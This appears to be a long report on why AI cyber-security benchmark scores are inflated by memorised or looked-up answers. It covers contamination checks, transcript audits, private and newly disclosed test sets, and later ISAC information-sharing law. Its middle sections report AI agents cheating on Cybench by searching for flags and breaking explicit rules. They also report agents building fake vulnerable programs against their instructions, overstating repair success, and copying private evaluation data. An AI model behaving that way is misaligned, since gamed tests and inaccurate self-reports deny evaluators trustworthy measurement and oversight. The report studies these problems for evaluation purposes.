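| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

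Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws, but none of the differences is statistically significant. In the version of the test without a description, GPT-4.1 triggered 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5 per cent, the same rate as on the whole benchmark. Memory probably gave these models little help.

The groups of newer flaws are small, though, so the check could miss a fairly large effect. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of the 142 newer flaws. If it had done as well on them as on the older ones, it would have solved about 14, and a difference of six could easily be luck. A gap has to reach about five percentage points to be statistically significant, which is half of GPT-4.1's overall score.

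The result may not carry over to stronger models either. The fixes are public and ARVO publishes the crashing inputs, so models could learn from these even if, as Wang and colleagues argue, nobody has published the complex reasoning needed to reproduce a flaw. GPT-4.1 did much better when shown the developers' fix, so a model that remembered the fix would presumably do better too. Nobody can repeat the check on CyberGym for a model with a cutoff after 21 April 2025, because the benchmark contains no newer flaws.

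The comparison also can't show whether agents looked up answers online. CyberGym includes only flaws that developers had fixed at least three months earlier, so an agent with web access could find the answer to a new task as easily as to an old one.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the separate stages of a break-in, using 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems that contain 208 weaknesses with CVE numbers and 83 without. The models did not do consistently better on flaws that predated their training cutoffs. But the team built the tasks itself and gave the models the relevant details of each flaw, so they had little to gain from remembering published answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about tests like the harder version of CVE-Bench, which gives the agent no information about the flaw.

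The models may have seen some of the 83 weaknesses without CVE numbers. Many are common problems, such as weak passwords and bad settings, that people often describe in blog posts, bug trackers and forums. Only one of the 12 systems was built around a flaw with no public documentation, and all the models missed it.

The 83 are better evidence of how much the models rely on orderly public records. When the team had the models plan web searches for a system's weaknesses, the models found 45 per cent of all the weaknesses on average, but only 17 per cent of those without a CVE number. On the two systems where every weakness had a CVE number, they found 77 and 69 per cent.

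Older and newer flaws can also differ in difficulty, as results from JavaVulBench suggest. Szolnoki and Antal took the benchmark's time-ordered test set of 12,139 Java functions and, for each model, marked those whose CVE record was older than the model's cutoff. These made up 59 per cent of the set for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 per cent for GPT-4o. If memory had helped, removing the marked functions should have lowered the models' scores, but six of the eight models did better. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.488 to 0.528, for example, while DeepSeek-v3's fell from 0.302 to 0.286 and CodeLlama's did not change.

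Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older flaws were harder. If so, that could hide a real benefit from memory, because the models would have done even worse on the older flaws without it. The scores come from samples of only 200 functions, so the small changes may also be due to chance.

Finally, the disclosure date can differ from the date the answer appeared. Developers sometimes publish a fix before the CVE record exists, MITRE's timestamps are often wrong, and outsiders can't verify a company's stated cutoff. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator wrongly counts 10 of the 70 exposed tasks as new. The "new" group then has 40 tasks, of which the model solves 8 + 12 = 20. The evaluator would report an ability of 0.5 on unseen flaws when the true figure is 0.4.

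### Removing test material from the training data

A company that controls a model's training data can remove test material before training. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Dream did this for two security models it built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The overlap was severe because the training data came from the same public sources as many of the tests, including 156,834 CVE records and MITRE's catalogues of weaknesses and attacks.

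The team first deleted the CVE records used in two parts of CTIBench, along with code whose fix appears in the held-out part of PrimeVul. A language model then rewrote the remaining sources as articles, short questions and conversations. The team left out multiple-choice questions because most of the tests use that format, and the model being trained might have learned the format itself.

Finally, the team compared every training sample with 27,201 passages from the tests. The software deleted any sample that shared 13 consecutive words with a passage, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The whole procedure removed about 3.78 per cent of the candidate samples, or roughly 130,000 out of 3.5 million.

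This kind of filter catches copies but misses paraphrases. Suppose a test contains the sentence "A missing length check lets a remote attacker read memory past the end of the buffer." A training sample might say "The program never checks the length, so someone on the network can read data beyond the buffer." The two sentences mean the same thing but share no run of 13 words, so the filter leaves the sample in the training data.

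This weakness matters particularly for MiST, because 233,828 of its training samples are deliberate paraphrases of the source documents. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such leaks. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions, which evade these filters.

The filters also covered only the data that Dream added, not the data Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen3 models. An outsider who tests a commercial model can't use the method, because the training data is secret.

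Some of the material the filters leave in is legitimate to train on. MiST's smaller model averaged 61.7 per cent across 13 security tests, compared with 48.6 per cent for the Qwen3 model of the same size. Several of the tests cover the contents of catalogues such as ATT&CK and CWE, and training on a catalogue is a fair way for a model to learn it. But the same score would be misleading as evidence that the model can analyse an unfamiliar flaw.

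Removing material also weakens a defensive product, which should cover as many past flaws as possible. Dream could train a second version on everything after testing the first, but the published scores would then be those of a slightly different model.

### Reading the transcripts

Cutoff comparisons and overlap filters both miss lookup, but lookup leaves traces in the transcript, the record of an agent's messages and commands. Most published audits of cyber tests concern Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions in which the agent has to obtain a secret string called a flag. Contestants publish their solutions after a competition, so a web search will often find them.

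The first audits found little cheating, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found agents searching for flags and solutions in about 0.3 per cent of its Cybench logs. The Meerkat study found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 per cent.

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found far more. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks and gave every agent web search. A language model read each transcript, and a program separately looked for suspicious searches and commands. The language model reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Under the audit's rules, agents could read about general techniques but not search for solutions to the particular puzzle.

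When the instructions did not mention cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated or tried to at least once, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1 per cent) involved cheating. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Nearly all the cheating was by web search.

Part of the gap between 0.3 and 37.1 per cent comes from how the figures were counted. CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, while the 37.1 per cent is a share of passes. The closest comparison is the share of all runs in which the agent tried to cheat. That was 33.0 per cent in the later study, still about a hundred times CAISI's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts, including searches that named the competition but found nothing useful, and deliberately left out any warning, which other evaluators may include by default.

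They then repeated the test with two warnings. The mild one told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not search for the solution. The stern one listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes | Passes with cheating | Tasks passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 | 26.1% |
| Mild warning (21 models) | 18.6% | 204 | 30 | 36.0% |
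| Stern warning | 8.5% | 185 | 11 | 34.4% |

The last column shows that 26.1 per cent was too low an estimate of what the models could do. An agent that copies a solution has no reason to work out the puzzle, so we don't learn whether it could have solved it honestly. When a warning discouraged copying, the models solved more tasks honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with no warning, only 8 of them cleanly. It passed 20 with the mild warning and 14 with the stern one, all cleanly. Compared with the warned models' honest results, cheating had raised the average pass rate by about six or seven points. Subtracting every cheated pass would put the increase at 15 points.

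Warnings are easy to add, but they don't stop all cheating. Eight models passed at least one task by cheating under the stern warning. The agents searched the web much less, but they looked for the flag on their own test machines in 20 runs, up from 15. In seven runs with the stern warning, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. The UK AI Security Institute, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, reported that every model it checked on cyber tests tried to cheat at least once.

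Each model attempted each task only once under each instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can move a model's result by about four tasks out of 23, so most differences between individual models could be due to chance. The change in Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes is too large for chance to explain.

The language model that read the transcripts often overlooked cheating in those longer than 100 messages. The average run had about 111, so the team added the other checks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, checked a similar AI reader against human judgements of 53 runs on a science benchmark. It was right about 94 per cent of the runs it flagged as copying, but found only 76 per cent of the copying. At those rates, a reader that flagged 50 runs would be right about roughly 47 of them and would miss about 15 other cases.

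Readers can't tell from a transcript whether a model recalled an answer unless the model mentions it. Shao and colleagues did not count three runs as copying because the model had answered from memory without using any tools. Kouremetis and colleagues used Cybench puzzles from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so some of the "clean" passes may also have relied on memory.

Shao and colleagues recommend measuring the inflation by comparing an agent's scores on the same tasks with and without a shortcut. On the science benchmark, removing access to the source papers lowered the score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure doesn't measure inflation on cyber tests, but evaluators could run the same comparison on CyberGym by giving only some agents web access.

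Cutting off the internet is a stronger control than a warning, but it isn't a guarantee. According to Hugging Face, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, agents under test gained unauthorised access to stored benchmark solutions in July 2026. However, Angulo and colleagues note a dispute over whether the agents reached an answer key.

### Danger tests and defence tests

The harm from an inflated score depends on what the score is used for. If a company is testing whether a model could help attackers, an inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The company may then restrict the model more than necessary, which takes a useful tool away from defenders. This harm is usually smaller than the harm from underestimating a dangerous model.

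The same inflation gives buyers of defensive tools false confidence. Suppose a company finds 1,000 flaws a year in its own private software and buys a patching agent that scored 0.68 on old public flaws. It keeps enough staff to repair the other 320 by hand. But nobody has published fixes for the company's flaws, so the agent repairs only 400, matching its rate of 0.4 on unseen flaws. The staff are left with 600, almost twice as many as planned. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect repair rate on SEC-bench may likewise overstate how well it would repair unseen flaws.

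The purpose of the test also affects how evaluators should correct for cheating. Throwing out every doubtful pass is prudent when testing a defensive tool but riskier when testing for danger. It would cut Claude Opus 4.8 from 19 passes to 8, although the model solved 20 tasks without cheating after a mild warning. A company that relied on the lower figure would seriously underestimate the model. Danger testers would do better to rerun the doubtful tasks without web access.

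Inflated scores can also make people less cautious about a dangerous model. Once it is widely known that published answers raise scores, a company that wants to release a model can dismiss a high score as memorisation, even when the ability is real. This would be harder if companies published their contamination checks alongside the scores.

Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed documents from the four developers in their study that report cyber tests (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and found no report of checking the results for cheating. Anthropic had reported a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark "saturated". In the Dreadnode test without a warning, the same model passed 20 of the 23 tasks, cheating on five of those 20.

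Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations on many subjects. Only 5 per cent fully reported their controls against test questions in the training data, and none fully reported controls against leaks through source documents. These figures are rough, because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed and looked at only one evaluation per document.

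### When looking up an exploit is the skill

Looking up a published exploit is arguably not always cheating, because real attackers do it too, as they did with React2Shell. An agent that is good at finding exploits is dangerous even if it could not have written them itself.

Angulo and colleagues count access to an answer as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the ability that the evaluator claims to measure. If the claim is that an agent with internet access can break into unpatched servers, the agent should have internet access during the test. CyberGym's easiest version even gives the agent the developers' fix, to imitate an attacker who studies a new patch.

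Published answers can raise an agent's Cybench score without showing that it could attack a real system, because a published solution to a puzzle can contain the flag itself. No web page gives the answer for a particular hospital's server. An agent that searches for the competition's name and copies the flag hasn't shown any skill it could use against that server, while an agent that finds an exploit and adapts it to a new target has shown a skill that it could use there.

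Adapting an exploit can be hard. Yang and colleagues wrote software that searched Metasploit's library for a module matching each flaw and ran it. The software produced the intended effect in only 5.6 per cent of the exploit tasks. The language models, which received the details of the flaw and wrote their own exploits, averaged 26 per cent. In nearly half of the failed samples, the models left out required parameters. One exploit needed twelve, and GPT-4o supplied four. A test that lets agents look things up can therefore still measure something useful if its target differs from the one in the published example.

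The objection also does not apply to claims about discovering unknown flaws, because those flaws have no published answers to look up. Thresholds like OpenAI's include the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and a high score on known flaws with web access is poor evidence that a model has crossed that part of the threshold.

Even when a test is meant to include looking up answers, the share of tasks with published answers should resemble what attackers face. Only about 21 per cent of CVE records have a public proof of concept. With that mix, the model in the invented example would succeed 0.21 × 0.8 + 0.79 × 0.4 = 0.48 of the time, compared with its benchmark score of 0.68. The realistic figure is probably higher, because attackers tend to choose flaws that already have a working exploit. If evaluators published success rates with and without available answers, readers could calculate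 the overall rate for the targets that concern them.

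## Tests built on unpublished or new vulnerabilities

Evaluators can avoid the problem of published answers by using tasks whose answers are unpublished or appeared after the model's training ended. Some build tests from newly disclosed flaws. Others enter AI agents in live hacking competitions, generate new tasks automatically, or use flaws known only to the finder and the software's maker.

### Newly disclosed flaws

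The simplest method is to keep adding recent flaws from the CVE catalogue, but setting each one up by hand took the CVE-Bench team between 5 and 24 hours. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides the setup among AI agents and finishes it in 48 minutes on average. One agent reads the CVE record and the pages it links to. Another writes the task description, tests and reference repair. A third builds a working copy of the vulnerable program without seeing the tests or the repair, so that it can't fake the expected result. Further agents run everything together and send any faults back to the agent responsible.

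The agents claimed to have built working tasks for 499 of 554 flaws published between May and December 2025, but 187 of those tasks failed a human check. In 94 cases the agents had written an imitation of the vulnerable program, although their instructions forbade it. Sometimes the real software was no longer available, and sometimes they decided it was too complex to set up.

Luo and colleagues built LiveCVEBench from the verified tasks. It has 190 repair tasks in 14 programming languages, and they plan to keep adding to it. Its newest tasks protect against a model remembering the fix from training but not against it looking the fix up, because the team uses only flaws that already have an official patch, as a safety measure.

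Nearly every model did worse on flaws disclosed after its release than on earlier ones. Judging by the agents' logs, this seems to be mostly because the models knew the older software better, and less because they had memorised the flaws. Qwen3-Coder, for example, needed an average of 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit on the newer flaws and 6.4 on the older ones. Knowing a popular program well would also help an agent do real work on it, so some of the advantage on older flaws reflects real ability.

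CyberGym-E2E can also be updated with new flaws from OSS-Fuzz. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7 per cent of the flaws disclosed before its knowledge cutoff and 13.0 per cent of the later ones, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Claude Opus 4.5, with no spending limit, did equally well on both. Refreshed benchmarks will keep having trouble telling such gaps from chance, because the newest model always has the fewest tasks that it can't have seen.

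### Live competitions

While a hacking competition is running, there are normally no published solutions to remember or look up. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) describe software that enters several AI agents in the same competition. The agents share one account, because separate accounts would fill the scoreboard with extra teams. A relay between the agents and the competition keeps a separate record of each agent's progress, so a puzzle solved by one agent does not appear as solved to the others. The relay passes on only the first correct answer to each puzzle.

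Lee and colleagues tested three models in two agent programs at five competitions in 2025. With three attempts at each puzzle, the agents solved 6.3 per cent on average. They solved 14.4 per cent of the puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, a fixed set from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Competition ratings suggest the two sets were about equally hard, but the ratings are rough, and the team can't say how much of the gap comes from models remembering the older puzzles. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

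The team limited each attempt to about $3, and the published percentages are consistent with a total of 176 puzzles, so one agent's full run would cost at most about $1,600. Timing is a bigger problem than cost. Competitions end, and the team could not repeat its runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. A model released a month later would face different puzzles, so its score would not be directly comparable. Once a competition is over, its puzzles also have the same weakness as Cybench's.

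### Generated tasks and planted flaws

Evaluators can also have AI write new tasks, as *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) does to test whether models write secure code. GPT-5 invents a small web service and writes its specification, and four models each write a version of the service. GPT-5 then writes functional tests and exploits for the service's likely weaknesses. To check an exploit, it takes one version and either repairs or introduces the flaw, which gives it a vulnerable version and a safe one. It keeps the exploit only if the attack works on the vulnerable version and fails on the safe one.

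A new task takes about two hours and costs under $4. A person then checks it in about 15 minutes, whereas writing one by hand takes three hours. To test the method, the team had it write exploits for 28 services from an older expert-made benchmark. A manual audit of all 71 exploits found only one unsound. However, exploits that overload a service were often spurious, and the team left that category out of its main results.

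These tasks don't come from real flaws, so there is no advisory or fix to find. The team has published its first 40, so those will become less useful as tests over time, but it can generate more. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that a test written by one model may favour models that share its biases. Von Arx and colleagues checked for this by generating another 40 tasks with different models. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and none did systematically better on tasks it had helped to write.

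That check can't detect blind spots that all current models share. The generated exploits missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' exploits caught, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. The method also covers only newly written web services. The team says generating tasks as subtle as the deep flaws in existing code is still an open problem.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) built CWE-bench by adding new vulnerabilities to open-source projects that once had a real CVE, and writing exploits for them. An agent gets the code and a description of the threats the program faces, but no hint of what is wrong or where. It has an hour and no internet access. Its repair must block the exploits and keep the program working. The tests reject the project's old published fix, so remembering that fix doesn't help.

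The team has published 100 of the benchmark's 250 tasks and kept the other 150 secret. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1 per cent of its attempts. The eleven models' scores on the public and secret tasks differed by 2.7 points on average. The public tasks were also new when the models took the test, so this small gap doesn't show that publishing tasks is harmless. The secret tasks will be more useful in a year or two. If later models improve much more on the public tasks than on the secret ones, contamination will be the likely reason.

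*VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a publicly known flaw in a component is exploitable in the software that uses it. It reports that security experts wrote all the answers by hand. The answers are kept secret, so agents can search the web for background on a flaw but can't find the verdict. This approach suits tests of triage, where looking things up is part of the job, but it requires experts to judge every case.

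### Undisclosed flaws

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, used five private software environments to test agents on flaws that had no public advisory or fix. Four contain flaws that the team investigated, including some still unpatched ones that it had reported privately to the software's makers. The fifth is a variant of a protocol that the team constructed.

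The team paired tasks on the same flaw, one requiring an agent to write an exploit and the other to repair the flaw without breaking the program. Each agent had up to three hours. Tests written by the researchers, not an AI judge, scored the work from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Seven combinations of model and agent program produced 68 matched comparisons.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
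|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 on attack and 0.217 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133 and 0.233. Heldt and colleagues caution that the two scales aren't equivalent, since half credit for an exploit and half credit for a repair are different achievements. The table therefore can't show that AI favours attackers overall, but averaging over all five environments would hide large differences among them.

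Agents got higher repair scores in three of the five environments when they were told where the flaw was in the code. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Sol reviewed its own repairs using either general or structured instructions, and the scores were the same in eight of nine matched pairs. The agents also overstated their results. Of 12 private repair tasks in which an agent said it had completely fixed the flaw, nine got less than full credit.

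The comparison set has 209 disclosed memory-safety flaws, and the team counted each attack or repair as a success or a failure. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, though chance could explain the difference between its two counts. It did better at repair mainly because it was a weaker attacker, repairing only three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 but exploiting 40 fewer. Results also varied by type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, but repaired only 11 of them. In a separate set of cryptographic challenges, repair scores were higher in both environments.

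The study can't show that the low scores on the private flaws reflect the models' true ability without published answers, as Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. The private and disclosed flaws differ in difficulty and scoring, and none of the models in the private comparison appears in the disclosed one. The team also chose software that it knew well enough to check, so the five environments aren't a random sample. Even without a public advisory for a private flaw, the training data may have contained something similar. Testers could measure the effect of lookup by giving the same agents web access and running them on the same flaws before and after publication. Measuring recall would be harder, because it requires an otherwise identical model trained after publication.

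The study found that another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (17.6 per cent) in which the original exploit had stopped working. A test interval is a period of a defender's work in which the code did not change between tests. Many benchmarks would have counted the repairs in those 92 intervals as successes. The intervals include unfinished work and often come from the same sessions, so 17.6 per cent is not a failure rate for finished patches.

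In another part of the experiment, attackers could read the defender's patch before responding. They won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, Heldt and colleagues also counted a round as an attacker's win if the repair didn't compile or broke the program, and they reviewed only five rounds in detail, so we can't assume that attackers got past a working patch in all 115 wins.

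### How many tasks a test needs

Private test sets tend to be small, so their scores are imprecise. If a model's true success rate is *p* and a test has *n* independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest at a success rate of 0.5, which the next table assumes.

| Tasks | Margin of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | A small private set |
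| 150 | ±8 points | CWE-bench's secret tasks |
| 384 | ±5 points | None |
| 898 | ±3 points | ExploitGym |

A model that solves 15 of 30 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. Halving that range takes four times as many tasks. Running each task several times, as CWE-bench does, reduces the effect of luck in single attempts but does not show how the model would do on other flaws.

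A low score on a small test gives limited reassurance. If a model fails all 30 tasks, its true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 about one time in twenty. Such a model would be useful to an attacker who can try hundreds of targets.

Tasks are also rarely independent, which adds to the uncertainty. The 209 disclosed flaws in Heldt and colleagues' comparison set come from 46 code repositories, and flaws in the same repository tend to be alike. If all the flaws are treated as independent, Claude Opus 4.7's deficit on repair is between 14 and 31 points. Allowing for the shared repositories widens the range to between 7 and 38 points, about as wide as 60 independent flaws would give.

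The money and time a larger test needs depend on where its tasks come from. At von Arx and colleagues' rates, 384 generated tasks would require about $1,500 and 96 hours of human checking. At CVE-Bench's rates, reproducing 384 published flaws by hand would take about 1,900 to 9,200 hours. A test of 384 undisclosed flaws would require somebody to find that many and use them in it before the fixes came out.

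### Government test sets

CAISI, the US government institute, relied on public tests to estimate the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, although government institutes seem well placed to hold private tests because they don't sell AI models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the public tests were ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and a collection of 285 competition puzzles, along with older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. CAISI's private tests measured other things, such as whether attackers can hijack an agent and whether a model refuses 30 malicious cyber requests.

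CAISI has some evidence that a private test can correct an inflated estimate of a model's ability. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated programming benchmark that CAISI wrote. Contamination is only one possible explanation for the gap, because the tests may also measure different skills.

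CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later used both public and private tests on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall cyber estimate on ExploitBench alone, so it gives that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models. The institutes also ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Ten attempts on a single network are weak evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

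A test can also stop being useful without leaking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK institute has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four levels of difficulty. By the time Help Net Security published *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's limited cyber suite. Those tasks could no longer show which model was better, so the institute would need harder ones even if the old ones stayed secret.

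NIST has also begun a programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a sealed environment. Its three initial tasks are all in image analysis, so it does not yet help with cyber tests.

### Who may check a private test

Outsiders can't easily find mistakes in a test they can't see. NIST suggests that evaluators share a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest hidden. CWE-bench follows this approach, though readers still have to trust that the 150 secret tasks are as well made as the 100 public ones. Heldt and colleagues published anonymised results and the analysis scripts, and they offer other researchers controlled access to the environments, subject to disclosure of the flaws. An institute could go further and let a second institute audit its whole test set.

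It is harder to keep test material secret from the company being tested. Evaluators usually run a commercial model on its developer's servers, so the developer receives the test material. This includes CWE-bench's secret tasks, because the agents can reach the model's servers, though nothing else on the internet. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" method that runs the model on the questions inside a protected computing environment, hiding the model's weights from the evaluator and the questions from the company. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software lets people analyse private data without obtaining a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

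Such methods matter most when the test contains unpatched flaws, because a leak could let criminals into real systems as well as spoil the benchmark. Heldt and colleagues used models on hosted services, so the companies running those services received whatever the agents sent them while working on the flaws. Agents can also leak data themselves. Heldt and colleagues recount that in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

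### How long to keep a flaw secret

While an evaluator keeps a flaw secret for a test, the software's users remain exposed, and an attacker may find the same flaw. That becomes more likely as AI tools improve. A reasonable rule would be to report every flaw immediately and test only while the maker prepares a fix. Testing then does not delay the fix, but evaluators can use each flaw only briefly.

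The size of such a test depends on how fast the evaluator finds flaws and how long each stays secret. If each stays secret for 90 days, Anthropic's current limit, maintaining a test of 30 flaws takes about 2.3 new ones a week. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic is adopting for serious flaws, the same test would need seven a week, and a test of 384 flaws would need about 90.

Few organisations find flaws fast enough to supply a large private test, but Anthropic has reported roughly 150 a week to open-source projects since Project Glasswing began. The organisations best able to supply such a test may therefore be the AI companies whose models it would examine. A test built from flaws that Claude found would leave out the ones Claude missed, so it would tend to favour Claude over its rivals. An independent institute could reduce this bias by pooling unpublished flaws from several companies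 and human researchers, but attackers would have a strong incentive to steal the collection.

### Dependence on the public supply

Most of the new tests still rely on the public databases. CVE-Factory favours records that link to a patch or an exploit, so incomplete records are less likely to become tasks. It also uses the weakness class to choose a varied sample, so wrong classes skew that sample. CyberGym-E2E needs OSS-Fuzz for its new flaws, and CWE-bench starts from projects with a CVE record.

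Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a fixed set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a changing set drawn from recent CVE records and current competitions. They mention the NVD as a possible source of new material, though its fully enriched records now disproportionately cover software that the US government uses. Evaluators could avoid that bias by working from the full CVE catalogue and filling in the missing details themselves, though this would take more work.

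Live competitions could continue if the CVE catalogue stopped, since their organisers write the puzzles. AutoBaxBuilder could also keep producing tasks, though it labels its exploits with CWE classes. Neither tests how well an agent handles accidental flaws in large, old programs. For that, evaluators need either the public archives or a private supply of real flaws.

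## Sector information-sharing bodies and the law behind them

Companies and governments also collect private security data when criminals attack their own networks. A hospital that has just stopped an intrusion knows which server the attackers used and what their malicious file looked like, and other hospitals could use both facts the same day. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) pass such facts on to their members. They can also warn members about a criminal who logs in with stolen passwords, which the CVE catalogue would not cover because it lists only flaws.

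### How one attack becomes a warning

Suppose an employee of a county government opens an email attachment that installs malware, which then contacts a server run by the attackers. The county's IT staff find the infected computer and send their ISAC the attachment, the server's address and the time of the attack.

The ISAC's analysts open the file on an isolated machine to see what it does. They also check the server's address, because criminals often rent space on machines that host legitimate websites, and blocking the whole machine would block those sites too. They remove anything that identifies the county, then send the other members an alert with the "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that would reveal the same attack elsewhere. Here these are the file's digital fingerprint and the server's address. Another county can load them into its security software, which will then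 delete the file and block connections to the server. It can also search its old logs for the address, and may find that the attackers have already got in.

Fast alerts matter most for new kinds of attack. In October 2026, Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice-president at MS-ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, told county officials that his staff were helping one member with something "novel but trending" and wanted to alert everyone immediately (National Association of Counties, *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut*, 2026).

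MS-ISAC also collects data automatically from about 400,000 endpoint security devices, nearly 1,100 intrusion-detection sensors and thousands of users of a protective DNS service, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and the protective version refuses to look up names on a list of malicious sites.

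### Why members hold back

When a company reports an attack, others can use the report against it. A customer whose data the attackers stole might cite it in a lawsuit as proof that the company knew about a weakness. A regulator might use it to justify a fine. If the report goes to the government, a journalist could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Competing companies also have to be careful about exchanging any information because of antitrust law.

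The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to remove these legal risks. It allows companies to monitor their own networks for attacks and share what they find with the government or each other. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), the law protects companies from liability for monitoring their systems, but not for operating defensive measures. Companies can share legally privileged material without losing the privilege, and the law limits how far the government can use shared information to enforce regulations. Shared information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

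To qualify for the protection, a company must use an approved channel, such as CISA or an ISAC, and make reasonable efforts to remove personal details not needed to understand the threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Safe Harbor at Risk as September 2025 Deadline Nears* (2025). The antitrust protection covers only the exchange of threat information, so two banks may share the addresses of servers that attacked them but may not discuss their fees.

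Sharing is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no duty to act on it, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. This matters for small organisations, because a hospital with one IT employee might prefer not to receive warnings if each one created an obligation.

The law does much less to protect victims from embarrassment. Removing the victim's name helps, but in a small sector the details can still reveal who it was. If an alert concerns a control system that only two water utilities in a state use, the other members can guess who was hacked.

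It also does nothing about free-riding, which weakens ISACs much as it weakens the funding of the CVE catalogue. Writing a report takes staff time during a crisis and mostly protects others, so each member does best by reading everyone else's reports and writing none. MS-ISAC's sensors partly solve this, because a member decides to share only once, when it installs them.

Another solution is to make reporting compulsory. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of essential services to report serious incidents to CISA, but the agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. The White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

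### MS-ISAC after the federal money

For about 20 years, federal money let MS-ISAC offer its services free to any state or local government. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half the centre's budget. The remaining federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, when CISA's agreement with MS-ISAC's parent, the non-profit Center for Internet Security, expired. The non-profit kept the services running, which Kizzee said would cost about $1 million a month, and began charging members.

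MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its funding ended, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of 70 per cent. Those members were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually, and 2,895 more covered by 15 states that pay for all their localities. Part of the fall came from the centre removing organisations that had neither paid nor cancelled. John Gilligan, who runs the parent organisation, said in June that it had just begun doing this, starting with those that used few services.

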